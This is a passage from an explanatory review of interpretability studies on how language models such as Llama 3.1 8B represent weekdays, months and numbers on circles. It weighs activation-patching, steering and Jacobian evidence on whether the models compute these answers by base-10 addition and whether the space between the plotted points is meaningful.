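Their most direct evidence that the model computes a sum comes from copying the relevant part of the activation from one prompt into an unrelated addition prompt. When they copied it from "six months after August", the model tended to output 14. Across the month prompts, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never output a month. Prompts with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both sums lead to March and would share a position on a circle with twelve positions.

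Copying also worked in the other direction. The activation from "6+8=" made the model answer a month question with February. When the model got a month question wrong, the copied activation often contained the right sum, so the model probably made the error when converting the sum to a month.

### The circles behind the sum

The addition does use circles, but they represent numbers. Each number n lies on several circles, with periods T of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and its angle on each circle is 2πn/T. On the circle with period 10, 14 is in the same place as 4 and 24. Feucht and colleagues found these circles using addition prompts and then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours.

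This worked well on average, but only with the circles enlarged to ten times their normal size, and it largely failed on some prompts. Goodfire's account of the same work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, acknowledges the enlargement and calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

A test on individual neurons avoids the enlargement. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 of the neurons in layer 18, about 0.2%, whose outputs overlap unusually strongly with the subspace containing the sum. They switched off first only these neurons, then only the others in the layer. The table gives the accuracy for durations of up to one cycle and for sums of numbers up to 100.

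| Task | Model unchanged | 28 neurons off | All the other neurons off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

These neurons clearly account for much of the model's performance on all four tasks. But without them the model still does better than guessing, so other parts of it must also contribute.

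The evidence for the base-10 account is weakest for weekdays. Numbers copied from weekday prompts came out four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. But when Feucht and colleagues used the number circles to change answers, they got the best results by setting Saturday to 0, which makes Monday 2. They call this "messy" and don't claim to know how the model numbers the days. They are confident that the 28 neurons help answer weekday questions, but the steps are much clearer for months.

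The model's errors are also more consistent with addition than with rotation. On month questions with durations of up to a year, Llama 3.1 8B made mistakes only when the answer fell in the following year. A rotation should pass December as easily as any other month. However, Llama 3 8B got 77 of 78 such questions right in experiments by Engels and colleagues, which used a different prompt, so these models do not always have trouble crossing into a new year.

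### When the intervention creates the effect

An intervention can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a small network in which one unit varies with the input but has no influence on the output, while another could influence the output but never varies. Suppose the activation along a direction that combines these two units is copied from one input to another. The difference in the first unit then changes the second, which changes the output. This makes the direction appear to carry the concept, although the network normally computes its answer through a third unit. One check is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and see whether copying along the rest has the same effect.

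Methods that learn where to intervene can also overstate what the model does. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares learned subspaces with copying the whole activation, which involves no learning. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of the activation add up to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole activation moves the answer by 1, one part might move it by 1.3 and the rest by −0.3. A method that rewards larger effects will tend to pick the first part.

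In one example, copying the activation's component along a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire input. The experiment used distributed alignment search with cross-entropy loss, as Feucht and colleagues did.

Feucht and colleagues' high success rates are therefore not enough to show that the model normally uses those subspaces. This objection is weaker for the copying between tasks, because they trained the month subspace to produce months and the addition subspace to produce numbers. Neither was trained to turn a month question into the number 14. Copying the whole activation also put the weekday answer at the last token from about layer 18.

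Engels and colleagues' maps are less prone to this problem because they fitted the maps to the positions of the activations, without rewarding any effect on the model's answer.

### Do the two results conflict?

The measurements are compatible because they cover different models and different steps. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day at its own token, mostly before layer 15, in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B combines the day with the duration at the last token, in layer 18. A model could identify the day from its place on a circle, convert it to a number, add the duration, and then place the answer on another circle.

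The two papers' interpretations of the circles differ. Engels and colleagues call them the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, which goes beyond what their interventions established. For Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence suggests that the model does not find the answer by rotating around the calendar circle. Gupta and colleagues cite this result as an example of a model that represents a concept on a circle without using the circle to compute.

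It is unknown whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also add in base 10. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that both represent each digit of a number on its own circle, and that moving a digit's representation around its circle often changes the number accordingly. Both models therefore have representations suited to base-10 addition, but they may not use them for calendar questions. The answer circle in Mistral doesn't settle this, because at layer 25 it could be the result of the calculation rather than something the model uses to calculate.

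An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B alone could connect the two findings. Researchers could move March to June on the circle at the month token, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and copy the sum from layer 18 into an addition prompt. If the number rose by three, the addition would be using the month from the calendar circle. If the number stayed the same, the model would be getting the month from another part of the activation.

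## Whether the space between the plotted points means anything

A plot of the weekdays contains seven clusters, and a circle drawn through them suggests that the arcs between the clusters also mean something. A point halfway from Monday to Tuesday might represent midnight, or uncertainty about which of the two days it is. The "continuous manifold assumption", as Gupta and colleagues call it, is that every point on a fitted shape corresponds to a meaningful value of the concept. Some SAE research relies on it. Bhalla and colleagues, for instance, steered a model by moving smoothly from one weekday's average activation to another's, and took the effect on its output as evidence that the manifold matters to the model's computation.

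The studies below use raw activations without an SAE, so they test how to interpret the shape, not whether an SAE reproduces it correctly. Encoder thresholds, which can turn a ring into separate rays, do not affect their results.

### Evidence for a continuous week

In their plots, Engels and colleagues found the days of the week at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. To look for intermediate values, they ran phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" through Mistral 7B and projected the layer 30 activations onto a plane fitted to the days. "Very early" moved each day towards the one before it, and "very late" moved it towards the one after. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. The plots show that the activations can shift in the expected direction, but not whether the model uses the shift or whether words unrelated to time would cause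 a similar shift.

A larger study tested what happens to a model's output along the arcs. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve, called a spline, through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, treating each output as a list of probabilities for the seven days plus one for everything else. The distance between two such lists, p and q, was

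d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

They then steered the model from one day to another through 50 intermediate activations, along the fitted curve or a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours. The same pattern appeared with months of the year, letters of the alphabet and ages.

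| Concept | Correlation with distance on the output curve: along the activation curve / straight | Total departure from the output curve when steering: along the activation curve / straight |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the path they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The search could have returned a quite different path, so this is good evidence that the curve is a better route between days than a straight line.

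This is weaker evidence that the arcs between the averages are themselves meaningful. The high correlations come from distances between the averages, and if both curves visit the days in the same order at even intervals, those distances will match regardless of the path between the averages. The output curve also passes through only seven averages, so between them the steered outputs are compared with another interpolation rather than with the model's answers to real questions.

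The same study includes one continuous variable, the position of a car in Mountain Car, a simulation in which the car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small video model on the simulation. When they steered between two positions along the fitted curve, the generated frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. Steering along a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars, followed by a jump. The model's training data included cars in the intermediate positions, which would explain why it represents them, whereas a language model has no text about days between Monday and Tuesday to learn from.

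### Smooth output without an intermediate value

The softmax at the end of a language model can produce smooth output on its own. If the difference between the logits of two neighbouring days falls steadily from 4 to −4 as the activation moves from one day to the other, the first day's share of their combined probability at five evenly spaced points is 98%, 88%, 50%, 12% and 2%. The change is gradual, but the halfway point is just a tie between two answers. Layer 28 is close to the end of Llama's 32 layers, so one would expect something like this whether or not real activations ever fall on the arcs.

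Models can also respond sensibly to inputs that no text could produce. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) blended the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas" into vectors that belong to no word. As they moved the blend from apples to bananas, Llama 3's answer to whether the fruit was red changed smoothly from yes to no. When asked for the fruit's most common colour, Llama 3 answered green in the middle of the range. They infer that the model assigns meaning to the blends. Perhaps it does, but the experiment also shows that a coherent answer at a point is not evidence that the model ever reaches that point without intervention.

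Gupta and colleagues therefore ask for two kinds of evidence. Ordinary inputs should produce activations in the space between the days, and moving an activation into that space should change the model's behaviour in a way that fits an intermediate value. They looked for both, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Seven regions of low sensitivity

Their ring is a closed spline through the average activations for the seven days. A coordinate u runs from 0 to 1 around it, with a day at each multiple of 1/7. If a prompt mentions day s, they replace the activation a at that word with

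a + σ(u) − c_s

where σ(u) is a point on the spline and c_s is the average for day s. This moves the activation around the ring while keeping whatever else the prompt contributed to it.

The prompts were sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Gupta and colleagues chose them because the arithmetic questions push the model to answer with a weekday, and that alone might produce discrete behaviour. Weekdays receive about 74% of the next-token probability on the arithmetic questions, compared with 2% at the end of the new sentences.

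Moving the activation around the ring at a steady speed in layer 2 changed the output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. The steps also became sharper from layer to layer, so the final conversion to words cannot be their only source.

The arithmetic questions gave the same contrast, which partly reconciles the two studies. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the answer late in the model, at the token where the answer appears. The step-like response comes from steering the starting day early in the model, at the starting day's own token. These are different rings at different stages of the calculation, and a change made at layer 2 passes through many more layers that can sharpen it.

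To measure sensitivity more directly, Gupta and colleagues used the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the layer 28 activation changes when each number in the layer 2 activation changes slightly. Its entries are J_ij = ∂y_i/∂x_j, where x is the early activation and y the late one, and its overall size is

‖J‖ = √(Σ J_ij²)

A small nudge in a random direction tends to have a large effect where this number is large. They calculated it at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. It had seven minima around the ring, one at each day of the week, and these continued outwards as spokes.

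The test assumes that real activations often lie on plateaus, where small disturbances have little effect on later layers, while artificial ones are more likely to lie on the slopes between plateaus. On that reading, the points for the days resemble activations the model normally produces, but the points along the arcs between them do not. The size of the effect also depends on the direction of the disturbance. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them.

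| Direction of the nudge | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction at right angles to the days' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together (‖J‖) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large numbers in the first row mean that later layers sort positions on the ring into seven days. They could do that even if layer 2 stored the position continuously, just as a digital clock can keep exact time but display only the hour. The other rows are better evidence that activations on the arcs are unusual for the model, because those nudges don't move the activation towards another day. In those rows, the effect is modest in two models and absent in GPT-2 XL.

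Gupta and colleagues also caution that researchers do not yet know what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks where real activations occur. The names of the days account for part of the pattern. When the team removed all weekday tokens from the output, the seven peaks became much smaller but did not disappear. The higher sensitivity between days might also be specific to the spline, although they point out that this would be a problem for anyone who interprets or steers along such a curve.

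### Clock times

If the ring represented continuous time, a prompt that mentions the time of day should move the activation along it. With noon at the centre of each day's region, midnight would be about halfway to the next day. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart in Llama 3.1 8B, so mentioning midnight should shift the angle by 22 to 30 degrees.

In prompts with clock times, Gupta and colleagues found the shift that Engels and colleagues had reported, but it never exceeded 6.3 degrees, or about three hours on a circle representing a week. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", moved the activations by similar amounts.

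A small shift might still matter if later layers used it. To find out, the team took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour that the model predicted. They then changed the activation at "Wednesday" in one of three ways, using changes of equal length:

| Change to the activation | Effect on the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to halfway to a neighbouring day | Less than 0.02 hours |
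| In a random direction | Less than 0.03 hours |
| In the off-ring direction that separates late from early | −1.8 hours towards early, +1.1 hours towards late |

Moving halfway to the next day changed the prediction by about a minute, whereas it would have changed by twelve hours if the ring worked as a continuous clock. The off-ring result shows that the experiment could detect a change in the time of day. The model represents the time of day at the weekday token, but in a direction that a plot of the ring leaves out.

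### Uncertainty and ordinary text

The arcs might instead represent doubt about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the adverbs from full confidence in one day, through an even split, to full confidence in the other, and recorded the activation at the full stop.

The team looked at individual points because averages could be misleading. If half the activations for an even split between Monday and Wednesday were at Monday and half at Wednesday, their average would point towards Tuesday, although no activation was there. For days two or three apart, the points formed two groups, one along each day's spoke. As the sentences became less certain, the points moved inwards but their angles hardly changed. At an even split, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than at full confidence.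 Once a sentence favoured the other day, most of the points were on that day's spoke.

Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly, so the evidence is weakest for the arcs that a viewer would most naturally read as "between Monday and Tuesday". The full stop also may not be the best place to look for doubt about the day, because in ordinary text the ring had shrunk to about a tenth of its size at tokens after the weekday.

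These tests only cover meanings that someone thought of in advance. To search more broadly, the team collected 49,678 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring and plotted the rest. At first, the plot seemed to support a continuous ring. The points for each day were typically scattered over 0.65 ring radii, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the clusters ran together and the arcs looked full.

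There are two ways for this to happen. The text before the weekday could rotate the activation around the ring, or it could push all seven days in the same direction. To separate them, write the activation for context c and day d as

a(c, d) = t(c) + r(d) + e(c, d)

where t is a shift that depends only on the context, r is the day's usual position, and e is anything that depends on both. The team replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, averaged the seven activations, and subtracted the average. This removes t and leaves any rotation in place.

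The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii, and the points formed seven clear clusters. Shifts common to all seven days had accounted for about 87% of the scatter, measured by squared distance. The arcs looked full because the plot overlaid thousands of slightly displaced rings. Ordinary text does not seem to fill the arcs, though a few unusual contexts could still produce intermediate activations without affecting the overall figure.

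### Colour as a continuous test

Continuity is hard to look for in weekdays because text contains only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

Some of the necessary measurements exist for models that accept images. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations for 100 hues, evenly spaced around the colour wheel, in each of three models. The averages formed an uneven closed curve. Hues that people would call green were bunched together, possibly because colour names influenced the shape. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes a simpler test, using a sequence of 11 images that changes from yellow through orange to red. The activations for these images also pass through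 intermediate positions.

These results are partly expected, because a vision network is a continuous function of its pixel values, so a gradual change in the image must produce an unbroken path of activations. Finding activations between two named colours therefore does not show whether the model uses them. The same argument does not apply to text, because there is no gradual change from the token "Monday" to the token "Tuesday".

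Savietto and colleagues have some evidence that the space between the points is meaningful. They asked the models which of several coloured squares was most similar to a target colour. The models' confidence followed the similarity between the colours' activations (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84) more closely than it followed distance on the colour wheel (0.60 to 0.66). They also changed the colour that a model reported, for example from red to blue for a rose. They did this by swapping one named colour for another, not by moving along the curve.

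A fuller test could fit a curve through every second hue and check whether the omitted hues fall on it, which is impossible with weekdays. Researchers could then steer an early layer from one hue to another, compare the model's output at each point with its output for a real image of that hue, and measure the Jacobian along the curve. If the model represents colour continuously, its sensitivity should not dip at red, orange and yellow and rise between them. The output would have to be a numerical colour code or a choice from a finely graded palette, because colour names would change in steps even if the activations were continuous.
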